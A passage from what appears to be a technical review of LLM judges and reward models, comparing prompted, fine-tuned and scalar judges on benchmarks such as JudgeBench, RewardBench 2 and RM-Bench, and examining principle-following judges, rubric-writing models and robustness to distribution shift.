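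JudgeBench has no safety questions. Tan and colleagues tested prompted, fine-tuned and scalar models on it, with results in percent.

| Judge | Kind | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high setting | Prompted, reasoning | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted, reasoning | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion parameters | Scalar | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Critic, 70 billion | Fine-tuned | 57.4 |
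| GPT-4o | Prompted | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompted | 52.3 |
| Prometheus 2, larger version | Fine-tuned | 40.3 |

The scoring favours scalar models, which score each reply separately and so can't contradict themselves when the order changes. Random guessing would give them 50% instead of 25%. Training raised Skywork-Critic's score five points above that of the Llama model it started from, but reasoning models from early 2025 or before did far better with no special training. Among the generative reward models, Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model later reached 73.0%, about level with DeepSeek-R1.

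A judge's rank on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In Wang, He and colleagues' *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the scalar model Starling-RM-34B scored 45.5% on RewardBench 2, below Eurus-RM-7B's 58.1%, but beat it on JudgeBench by 63.8% to 58.4%. *JudgePanel* (2026) compared general and specialised judges on four benchmarks and found that the specialised ones, even with 70 billion parameters, were not consistently better. The same team then trained a judge about a fifth of that size and reports that it beat all of the larger models. Their results count against many existing trained judges, but not against training a judge.

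### A tuned open model against GPT-5.2

In February 2026, Together AI, which sells fine-tuning, published *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2*. It reported that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, beat GPT-5.2 as a judge after DPO training on about 1,500 items from RewardBench 2. On 297 other items from the benchmark, the tuned model scored 62.63% (186 items) and GPT-5.2 scored 61.62% (183 items).

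A difference of three items is well within sampling error, since with 297 items each score has a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way. Comparing the two judges item by item does not support the claim either. Even if the tuned model was right on three items that GPT-5.2 got wrong, and the reverse never happened, two equally good judges would split three disagreements that unevenly a quarter of the time.

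Qwen3 235B, another open model, also scored 62.63% without tuning, and tuning lowered its score to 61.28%. Tuning raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 172 items to 186, and that gain may well be real. But the training and test items came from the same benchmark, so the gain is weak evidence about other kinds of question.

Together AI ran each comparison in both orders and counted ties as failures. It attributes the many ties to position bias. GPT-5.2 tied 71 times and picked the wrong reply 43 times, while untuned Qwen3 tied 48 times and picked the wrong reply 63 times. Excluding ties, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time and Qwen3 75%, so the ranking depends on whether ties count as failures.

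Two other things are odd. The training examples were benchmark questions with a preferred and a rejected reply, so DPO taught the model to write better replies, and the company assumed this would make it a better judge. Its judges also averaged only 10% on the Focus domain, where prompted models in Malik and colleagues' table scored between 80% and 92%. The company says quality in this domain is subjective, but such a large gap suggests that the company's set-up differed in some way.

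### Objections

One objection to prompting a frontier model is cost. Suppose a judge that supplies rewards for training reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 for each reply. At the GPT-5.4 prices that Lail and Markham list, $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, one call costs about 0.8 cents. Scoring eight replies to each of 100,000 prompts would cost about $6,600, or $31,800 if the judge samples eight judgments of each reply. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in the family, would cost about $540 with one judgment per reply, but it is less accurate. Together AI puts gpt-oss-120b at about a fifteenth of GPT-5.2's price, but that saving comes from using an open model and doesn't depend on fine-tuning it as a judge.

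Closed weights also leave version changes to the provider, a problem the Prometheus team had with GPT-4. Some model names include a date, but names such as "gpt-5.5" do not, so a reader cannot tell from the name whether the provider has changed the model since. A provider can also block requests. Microsoft's Azure content filter blocked some of Lail and Markham's, a serious limitation for a judge of harmful content. Prompting an open model avoids these problems, though it may mean giving up the strongest judge.

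The most serious objection to using a prompted judge for value-laden judgments is that it applies its developer's priorities. Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges to choose the better reply in 50,013 pairs and, separately, to say which reply had more of each of 87 qualities, such as detail or clarity. After the team excluded two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges who disagreed about which reply was better still agreed on these qualities 85.9% of the time. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific.

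They then fitted a formula to each judge's choices, with a weight for each quality. A judge's weights barely changed when they fitted the formula to different halves of the data, but the weights differed a good deal between judges. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma 4 31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness. A developer who upgrades for better accuracy may therefore also get a judge that weighs these qualities differently.

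Because the method uses only a judge's answers, it can reveal some of these priorities without access to the weights. The team also changed the priorities by refitting the formula to human or benchmark labels, without changing the model. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, although part of the gain came from one benchmark where differences in style made the labels easy to predict. The team compared refitting with fine-tuning on four models. Refitting did better on all four with 256 labels from each dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three of them with all the training labels. Using all 87 qualities takes 174 calls to the judge for every pair, and someone still has to choose whose labels to fit.

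## The case for training judges to apply whatever criteria they are given

Fine-tuned judges may be rigid because of the data they are trained on, not because of fine-tuning itself. On this view, a judge trained on one idea of a good reply learns that idea and stops responding to its instructions. Training it on many criteria, including conflicting ones, would teach it to read and apply whichever criterion it is given. Such a judge would be as cheap to run as a small model and as flexible as a prompted one, and its users would set the standard instead of its developers.

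Huang and colleagues tested the four fine-tuned judges from 2023 and found evidence that such judges can fail to apply the criteria in their prompts, which is the problem this training is meant to fix. They gave two of the judges, Auto-J and Prometheus, a prompt that asked specifically about toxic language. Auto-J classified 87.4% of cases correctly with this prompt and 87.7% with its ordinary prompt about general quality. Prometheus did better with the ordinary prompt, at 81.2% against 77.1%. The one clear exception was a set of safety comparisons, where a special prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. They also trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller than the judges, on the same data, and it did almost as well as the judges on three of the four test sets. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task.

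### The same replies under different principles

Developers can prevent this by showing the judge the same replies under several principles that call for different verdicts. For example, in the question about the friend's disability benefit, reply A explains the options and reply B tells the user to report the friend today. A third reply, C, might say only that the decision is up to the user. The table shows two training items with invented reference scores from 1 to 5.

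| Principle given to the judge | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour replies that set out the options and leave the choice to the user | 5 | 1 | 2 | A, C, B |
| Favour replies that say plainly when something is illegal and encourage reporting it | 2 | 5 | 1 | B, A, C |

A judge that always ranks the replies A, C, B gets all three pairs right on the first item. On the second item it gets only A over C right, the pair with the smallest gap. No fixed order is right for both items, so the judge can get both right only by using the principle.

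A scalar reward model that takes in only the question and the reply can't learn these items, because it would get A and B twice with opposite labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best it could do is give them equal scores, which predicts 50% and produces a loss of 0.69 each time. A judge that also receives the principle can bring its loss close to zero. In GRPO training, evaluations that rank A first regardless of the principle would earn low rewards on the second item, while those that reason from the principle would earn high rewards on both.

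### RewardAnything and its 200 principles

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a generative reward model with 8 billion parameters to apply whatever principles it is given. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for a new benchmark called RABench. For each combination of a prompt and a principle, ten language models wrote replies that tried to follow the principle. Four other models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored and ranked the replies. An algorithm kept the longest ordering in which every pairwise preference had support from at least three of the four. Two people checked each benchmark ranking, and the team kept the 1,002 that both considered valid, but nobody checked the roughly 4,000 training items.

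The judge reads a principle, a prompt and the whole list of replies, then writes its reasoning, a score for each reply and a ranking. Accuracy makes up 85% of its reward in GRPO training, and correct format makes up the other 15%. The accuracy part penalises mistakes more when the reference scores are far apart. On the second invented item, ranking C above B would be penalised more than ranking C above A.

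The table shows the share of reply pairs in RABench that each judge ordered correctly, in percent.

| Judge | All prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything, 8 billion parameters | 81.9 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 72.8 | 83.3 |
| FsfairX, a scalar reward model | 71.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, the untrained base of RewardAnything | 71.3 | 77.7 |
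| RewardAnything without principles in training or testing | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| RewardAnything with supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3 | 66.4 |

Training raised the base model's accuracy by more than ten points on principles it had not seen, and removing the principles lowered it by 14.5 points, so the judge uses them. GPT-4.1's narrow lead means little, because GPT-4.1 helped to write the answer key. But a judge that never saw the principles was still right 67.4% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, probably because some replies are better under almost any principle. The ten models also wrote new replies for each principle, so the verdicts conflicted less than in the invented items, where the replies stay the same.

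The safety results are more troubling for this approach. A scalar model with no training in following principles scored within two points of RewardAnything on safety prompts, which suggests that the principle seldom changed which reply was better. The benchmark's principles mostly concern how a reply is written, so its safety prompts may be a weak test of judges that have to apply competing ideas of harm.

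RewardAnything did best on RM-Bench, where Yu and colleagues gave every judge a principle that put factual accuracy above length and style. It scored 86.4%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4.1 and 75.0% for untrained Qwen3-8B. It beat the base model by ten points on the hardest pairs, which set a short correct answer against a detailed wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.6% on the mathematics pairs, worse than guessing, so something probably went wrong with its prompt or with how the software read its answers.

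### R3 and variety in tasks

*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) relies more on varied tasks than on conflicting principles. Its judges accept any rubric at run time and can score one reply, compare two, or give a true-or-false verdict. From 45 public data sources with over 4 million examples, the team selected 20,000 that differed as much as possible. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and a verdict for each, and removing those with wrong verdicts left about 14,000. For a smaller set of 4,000, the team also removed examples that a 4-billion-parameter model got right all five times. They trained the judges with supervised fine-tuning.

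This worked better for R3 than it had for RewardAnything, perhaps because R3's examples included written reasoning. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 83.5% to 71.2% when the team left out the reasoning, and to 76.3% when they left out the rubrics. The next table shows RM-Bench accuracy (%) before and after training on the 14,000 examples.

| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
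| Qwen3-4B | 64.3 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 85.6 | 74.0 |
| R3 built on Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 93.0 | 74.7 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.4 | 88.0 | 70.7 | 91.0 | 81.5 |
| R3 built on Qwen3-14B | 73.4 | 93.8 | 79.1 | 89.5 | 84.0 |

The larger judge improved in mathematics and code but got slightly worse in chat and safety, the two domains where verdicts depend most on values. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general reasoning model, scored higher than the larger judge, at 86.2%.

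R3's rubrics vary less than its data. For comparisons and true-or-false verdicts, the team filled in templates with three phrasings. For scoring single replies, they reused existing rubrics, including those from Prometheus, or had GPT-4.1 mini write new ones. The correct verdict came from the original dataset, so the training data seldom, if ever, showed the same reply winning under one rubric and losing under another. R3 learned to judge many kinds of task, which is useful, but its training data did little to teach it to change its verdict when the criteria changed.

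### A written policy supplied at run time

Content moderation is a natural use for a judge that applies whatever criteria it is given, because every company has its own rules and revises them. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as versions of its general gpt-oss models further trained to reason from a supplied written policy to a label. A developer can read the reasoning behind a label and change the rules by editing the policy. For example, a benefits office might bar replies that accuse a named person of a crime, and later allow them when the user has described evidence.

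OpenAI tested the models by giving them several written policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the labels were right under all of them. According to CometAPI's summary, *GPT-OSS-Safeguard*, the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%, and the gpt-oss models without the extra training scored 32.5% and 32.1%.

These scores look low because the test is strict. If each item had five written policies and the errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time would get all five right about 47% of the time. On the same assumptions, GPT-5's score corresponds to about 85% accuracy per policy and the untrained larger model's to about 80%.

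The gain over gpt-oss, 14 points for the larger model, is the strongest result because it comes from comparing the same model before and after training. The three-point lead over GPT-5 is weaker evidence because OpenAI wrote the test, and the test's policies may resemble those in the training data. OpenAI has also released stronger general models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the reasoning can be too slow or too expensive to run on all content. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

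### Training the model that writes the rubric

Another option is to leave the judge untrained and train a second model to write a rubric for each question. A good rubric can turn a hard judgment into a few checks that even a weak judge can make.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, reward a rubric for helping a small fixed judge tell a better reply from a worse one:

reward = 0.7 × (judge's score for the better reply − its score for the worse reply) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

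Suppose a specific rubric leads the judge to score the two replies 0.8 and 0.3. The reward is 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.3) + 0.3 = 0.65. If a vague rubric leads it to score both replies 0.9, the reward is 0.3. The same 8-billion-parameter model also learns to write better replies, using the rubric-based scores as its reward. Training alternates between the two tasks every 50 steps.

EvoLM needs no human labels for these pairs. One of its methods pairs a reply the model has just written with one from earlier in training and treats the later one as better. This is reasonable for mathematics. On the benefit question, however, the later reply only reflects how the model's writing has changed, and the rubric writer would learn to justify that change whether or not it was an improvement.

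Li and colleagues then gave the trained model's rubrics to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the judges' accuracy on RewardBench 2, in percent, with these rubrics and with rubrics from the same model before training.

| Judge applying the rubrics | Average, untrained rubrics | Average, trained rubrics | Safety, untrained | Safety, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, used in training | 26.2 | 46.0 | 25.0 | 43.5 |
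| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 62.4 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 48.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 31.9 |

The 22.7-point gain for Qwen3-8B is the headline result, but 10 of those points come from the Ties domain, where its score rose from 20.3% to 82.2%. Over the other five domains, the average rose from 43.6% to 58.4%. That is close to the 57.0% it scored with no rubric at all in *Beyond Rubrics*, where it saw the four replies together. The trained rubrics may therefore mostly have repaired the damage that poor rubrics had done. Outside the Qwen family, the gain was small for OLMo and negative for Mistral, and safety accuracy fell for both. (Mistral did gain 13.6 points on JudgeBench.)

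The trained rubrics were more concrete. Criteria consisting only of a label, such as "clarity", fell from 21.9% of the total to 0.3%, while those naming a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one mathematics problem, most of the weight went to a criterion that contained the answer, a maximum area of 144. The rubric writer had in effect solved the problem, and the judge only had to look for the number. A rubric for the benefit question might similarly require the reply to suggest talking to the friend first. A judge can easily check this, but the rubric writer has already decided most of the moral question.

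The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 is far more accurate on RewardBench 2 than any of these judges. Yet a model trained on its scores averaged 59.7% on twelve benchmarks of general ability, while the model trained with EvoLM's rubrics averaged 69.3%. Accuracy on preference benchmarks may therefore not reflect a rubric writer's value.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write rubrics by rewarding agreement between them. The model writes eight rubrics for a question, a fixed language model writes a reply to satisfy each one, and every rubric then scores every reply. A rubric gets a high reward if the reply written for it also scores well under the others, with smaller rewards for separating good replies from bad ones and for avoiding repetition.

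To test the result, the team had a fixed judge, Qwen3.5-27B, score eight models' replies to 700 questions on health, finance, law and research. They compared the models' rankings under generated rubrics with those under expert-written rubrics.

| Rubric writer | Rank correlation with expert rubrics | Pairs in the same order | Length of rubric in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRubric, 14 billion parameters | 0.457 | 60.9% | 1,266 |
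| GenRubric, 4 billion | 0.427 | 59.4% | 1,199 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.434 | 58.0% | 647 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.406 | 53.8% | 511 |
| RubricARM, an earlier trained writer, 8 billion | 0.244 | 31.3% | 144 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0.178 | 41.3% | 266 |

A small trained model did at least as well as GPT-5.2, and Chen and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to fields it wasn't trained on. But its rubrics were twice as long, and longer rubrics produce more distinct scores and fewer ties. Pairwise figures as low as 31.3% suggest that ties hurt the models that wrote short rubrics. Prompting GPT-5.2 to write longer rubrics would have made the comparison fairer.

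Rewarding agreement also works against minority views. Suppose six of the eight rubrics for the benefit question favour leaving the choice to the user and two favour reporting fraud. If a reply scores 1 under rubrics that share its view and 0.2 under the others, each majority rubric earns (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.8 and each minority rubric earns 0.4. Training would then favour whichever view the model already wrote most often.

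*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) improves rubrics without training a model to write them. Prompted models propose a criterion and test whether it makes replies better. One model writes a reply that satisfies the criterion, then edits the reply to violate it. Next, it writes a strong reply that violates the criterion and edits that one to satisfy it. The criterion stays only if a comparing model prefers the satisfying version both times. The second test is there to catch unnecessary criteria. In the paper's example, a criterion requires the answer to a multiple-choice question to check the options in two separate steps. It passes the first test because the edit removes the whole explanation, but fails the second because a one-step explanation is just as good.

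The team also added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked models to pick the better rubric from each pair. On cases drawn from HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked correctly 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics' text and 91% of the time when it compared replies written to satisfy them. This is good evidence that a rubric's wording is a poor guide to its effects. On value-laden questions, though, the comparing model's preferences decide which criteria are kept, so the method reintroduces the prompted judge's priorities at an earlier step.

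### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Developers can also keep a narrow fine-tuned judge and use a stronger model for cases outside its training. Huang and colleagues proposed CascadedEval, which does this. It measures the fine-tuned judge's uncertainty by the entropy of its token probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one token. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give an entropy of about 0.10, and 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.67. CascadedEval averages the entropy over the tokens of the judgment and subtracts the same measure for the judge's base model, to isolate the confidence gained from fine-tuning. It then sends the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4.

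Over four test sets, JudgeLM alone averaged 69.7% accuracy and GPT-4 alone averaged 78.9%. Sending half of JudgeLM's cases to GPT-4, chosen by confidence, raised the average to 77.5% with half the spending on GPT-4. The same method raised Auto-J's average from 69.1% to 77.2%. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have given JudgeLM about 74.3%, so choosing cases by confidence added about three points.

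Wu and colleagues compared their system with Uncertainty-Router, a 2026 system that uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model and calls DeepSeek-R1 when that model is uncertain. Uncertainty-Router scored 81.9% on RM-Bench, six points lower than their system, which needs no outside judge.

Neither method helps when the user's criteria differ from those the judge learned, because the judge's confident mistakes never reach the stronger model. A judge trained to apply stated criteria would be a better first stage if its confidence depended on the criteria as well as the replies.

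### How new are the unseen principles?

The main objection is that the principles in these tests may be new only in their wording. Yu and colleagues wrote all 200 of their principles and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Their published examples ask for relevant illustrations, a clear structure, an encouraging tone, coherent reasoning and concise language without jargon. A judge that has learned to reward concise language has already learned something about judging clear structure. Few readers would object to any of these qualities, so the examples don't test whether a judge can apply a standard it would normally reject. Similar language models also supplied the verdicts in both sets, so the judge could have learned how those models interpret instructions in general.

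Prometheus gives reason to take this objection seriously. It did as well on rubrics it had not been trained on as on those it had, but a smaller version did no better when Huang and colleagues told it to look for toxic language. Success on held-out rubrics from the developers' own collection did not mean that the judge could follow other people's instructions.

R3's evidence is harder to interpret. Anugraha and colleagues say the judge has not seen any of the test rubrics, so we cannot compare its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar criteria to tell how much it loses. Many of R3's rubrics also come from templates, so some of the unseen ones may be close copies of those in training.

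Yu and colleagues did test one principle from outside their collection. It told the judge to favour refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, and being gentle and offering an alternative when refusing, and it ranked these goals in case they conflicted. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with the judge's scores as the only reward. The resulting model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original model or one trained with a scalar reward model, and more of its refusals offered an alternative. This test is more convincing, but it covers only one principle, which most developers would already agree with. The team also did not train a model on scores from GPT-4.1 prompted with the same principle, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer needs a specially trained judge to apply such a principle.

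EvoLM's results were weaker on its test with expert rubrics, which is further from its training data. With EvoLM's rubrics, the small judge agreed with the experts' ordering of replies on 58.4% of HealthBench pairs, compared with 52.5% using GPT-4.1's rubrics and 50% for guessing.

A stricter test would judge the same replies under opposing principles, written and labelled by people who disagree, such as counsellors and fraud investigators.

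## Do trained judges hold up on new questions, newer models and unfamiliar tasks?

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Suppose a developer trains a judge to choose the better of two replies to questions like the one about the friend's disability benefit. Four things might change later:

- The format: someone asks the judge to score a single reply from 1 to 5.
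- The aspect: someone asks only whether a reply insults people who claim benefits, although the training labels recorded overall quality.
- The source of the replies: they come from a model released after the judge's training.
- The question: a user asks whether to report a parent's unpaid tax.

### New formats

Huang and colleagues ran the four fine-tuned judges from 2023 on each other's test sets, changing each judge's usual prompt as little as possible. In the table, the first three results columns show percent agreement with each test set's labels, and the last shows correlation with the Prometheus reference scores.

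| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, comparing two replies directly | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus, scoring each reply | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

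On their own test sets, JudgeLM came within two points of GPT-4, Auto-J was about three points behind it, and PandaLM was about seven behind. Prometheus did better than GPT-4, but on data that suited Prometheus.

Some trained judges did better than others on comparison tests from another developer. JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM on PandaLM's test, and Auto-J did better than PandaLM there, but PandaLM lagged far behind on JudgeLM's test. Performance fell much more when the task changed from comparing replies to scoring them, or the reverse. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained to compare replies, scored single replies with a correlation of only about 0.4. Prometheus, which was trained to score, did worse than guessing when comparing two replies directly, perhaps because it kept scoring one instead. Having it score each reply and then comparing the scores helped a lot, but it still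 trailed GPT-3.5 on two of the three comparison tests.

All four judges were trained on single exchanges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with several turns, they were right 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

Prometheus 2 was trained both to score answers and to compare them, but it did poorly in a third format, a two-way verdict such as "harmful" or "not harmful". Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested this format on 534 items in eight categories. The 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 did worse than a prompted Qwen2.5 7B in every category except personal information. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that the verdict format was new to Prometheus 2, or that it lacked the reference answers it relies on. It had also produced unexpected results with their own prompts, so they had to use its developers'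 prompt. The categories are small, and one person labelled all the items.

An unfamiliar format can also make a reward model appear to have poor moral judgment. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models on ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. It first presented each item as the reply to one fixed yes/no question, a format very unlike the chat data that reward models train on. On the items about utilitarianism, five models were right 42% to 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With an instruction that matched the task, the same models reached 69% to 79%. On properly matched pairs of commonsense moral items, accuracy rose from 39–89% to at least 96%.

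### New aspects

The tests on unseen principles described above, which are tests of new aspects, had mixed results. The judges that Huang and colleagues tested did worse. The team repeated its toxicity test of Auto-J and Prometheus for factuality, using HaluEval, a dataset of answers, summaries and dialogues that may contain invented facts. In all six comparisons, accuracy was 0.4 to 2.4 points lower with the factuality prompt than with the ordinary one. With the factuality prompt, the two judges were right 45% to 63% of the time, compared with 72% to 85% for GPT-4.

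Huang and colleagues conclude that these judges had lost their general ability to understand instructions. Similar accuracy under two prompts is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a judge could change many verdicts and still get the same number right. The paper does not report how many verdicts changed.

The paper's tests of prompting techniques are more direct evidence. When prompted to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their original output format and wrote no reasoning first. Adding two to four worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. Results for the closed models were mixed, although the paper says that both techniques greatly improved them. Reasoning first raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the PandaLM test by 5.6 points, but worked examples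 lowered GPT-4's by 10.9.

### What the judges had learned

To test their diagnosis that fine-tuning had turned the judges into single-task classifiers, Huang and colleagues trained three new judges on each original judge's data. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which wrote its verdicts as text. The second was Vicuna with a linear layer that outputs a label or score instead of text. The third was DeBERTa, a much smaller text classifier.

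All three gave very similar verdicts. On the JudgeLM test, the F1 score between any two of them was 83 to 85, while each scored only 64 or 65 against GPT-4. The Prometheus data allow a sharper test. If two judges are alike only in tracking the reference scores, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of their correlations with the reference. The table compares this product, calculated from the paper's results on familiar rubrics, with the observed correlations.

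| Pair of judges | Expected from the reference alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna writing text, Vicuna as classifier | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna writing text, DeBERTa | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Vicuna as classifier, DeBERTa | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Vicuna writing text, GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Vicuna as classifier, GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| DeBERTa, GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The trained judges deviated from the reference scores in the same ways, and GPT-4 did not deviate in those ways. Since DeBERTa and Vicuna have different architectures, the shared pattern most likely comes from the training data. This supports the diagnosis but does not show that the pattern is bad.

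Four trained judges did much worse than GPT-4 on LLMBar, a benchmark where the wrong output often looks better. In its Neighbor set, the wrong output is a good answer to a similar but different instruction. The judges were right 16.5% to 23.1% of the time on this set, compared with 64.2% for GPT-4. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a judge that scores 16.5% is clearly detecting some difference between the outputs, probably their polish, and preferring the wrong one. Even on LLMBar's ordinary items, the judges were right only 53% to 70% of the time, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4.

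LLMBar's filtering against ChatGPT-based judges makes the adversarial sets somewhat unfair, especially to PandaLM, which had learned from GPT-3.5's verdicts. A bigger problem is that LLMBar never tested the untrained base models. A judge can gain a lot from training and still be far behind GPT-4, so the study can't show whether training damaged these judges or whether small models from 2023 were already poor at the task. JudgeBench did make that comparison, and Skywork-Critic with 8 billion parameters beat its prompted base model by 12.6 points.

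*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that judges can score almost perfectly on new tasks after learning the wrong thing. It tested judges that read the record of an AI agent's failed task and name the step where it went wrong. On 311 records from tasks that were not in the training data, fine-tuning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 5.5% to nearly 100% and an 8-billion-parameter model from 51.4% to nearly 100%. The researchers then extended each record with later steps, leaving the mistaken step unchanged. The trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained 8-billion model lost 4.5. The trained judges' wrong answers tended to fall just after the original reasoning had ended. They had apparently learned to find the end of the reasoning, which was a reliable clue to the mistake in the training data.

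Testing on held-out records could not have exposed this, because those records contained the same clue. A judge of advice might learn a similar shortcut if the better replies in its training data usually end by telling the user that the choice is theirs. It might then favor replies with that sentence, and testing it on new questions from the same source would not reveal the shortcut.

### Replies from newer models

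Singh and colleagues studied how well fine-tuned judges keep up as the models they judge improve. They used two datasets with known answers, DeepScaleR (about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and philosophy). Nine open models each answered every question 20 times and fell into two groups by accuracy. On DeepScaleR, four weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B, were right 17% to 26% of the time, while five stronger and mostly newer ones, such as Gemma 3 12B, were right 42% to 50% of the time.

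Each item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, as in JudgeBench. The team trained judges from three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) using SFT, DPO or both. One version of each judge was trained on the weaker models' answers and another on the stronger models' answers to the same questions. No judge was trained on answers from its own base model.

In the definitions below, J_weak is the judge trained on weaker models' answers, and J_strong is the judge trained on stronger models' answers. The subscript on Acc shows which models' answers the judge is evaluating.

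- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong)

The table gives the consistent accuracy (%) of judges trained with both SFT and DPO, measured on DeepScaleR questions that were not in the training data.

| Base model | Judge's training | Weaker models' answers | Stronger models' answers |
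|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| | Weaker models' answers | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| | Stronger models' answers | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| | Weaker models' answers | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| | Stronger models' answers | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | None | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| | Weaker models' answers | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| | Stronger models' answers | 68.5 | 71.1 |

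For Ministral 8B, FutureProof is 53.3 − 56.7, or about −3.5 before rounding. RefreshAdvantage is +7.6, BackCompatibility is +2.1 and CompatibilityShift is −2.0.

FutureProof was negative for all 15 judges trained on weaker models' answers, nine on DeepScaleR and six on MMLU-Pro, where the paper gives no scores for Llama. The drops ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points on DeepScaleR. On MMLU-Pro they were all under two points, and with 2,500 test pairs, sampling error could account for any one of them. Retraining on stronger models' answers helped all 15 judges, by up to 7.6 points. The paper's text attributes the largest gain to Mistral Small 24B trained with DPO, but its table shows 4.4 points for that judge and 7.6 for Ministral 8B trained with the combined method. With DPO alone, the two models gained almost the same amount, which weakens the paper's claim that larger judges benefit more from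 retraining.

The three base models, which had no training as judges, also did worse on stronger models' answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the nine DeepScaleR judges. Stronger models' mistakes are probably harder to spot. On this evidence, training on weaker models' answers did not make judges less robust on average, although it did for some, including Mistral Small 24B with the combined method. Every trained judge still scored well above its base model on the stronger models' answers.

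Retraining is still worthwhile because a judge trained on recent answers judges them better and loses little on old ones. BackCompatibility for the three judges in the table was −0.9, +2.1 and −2.9.

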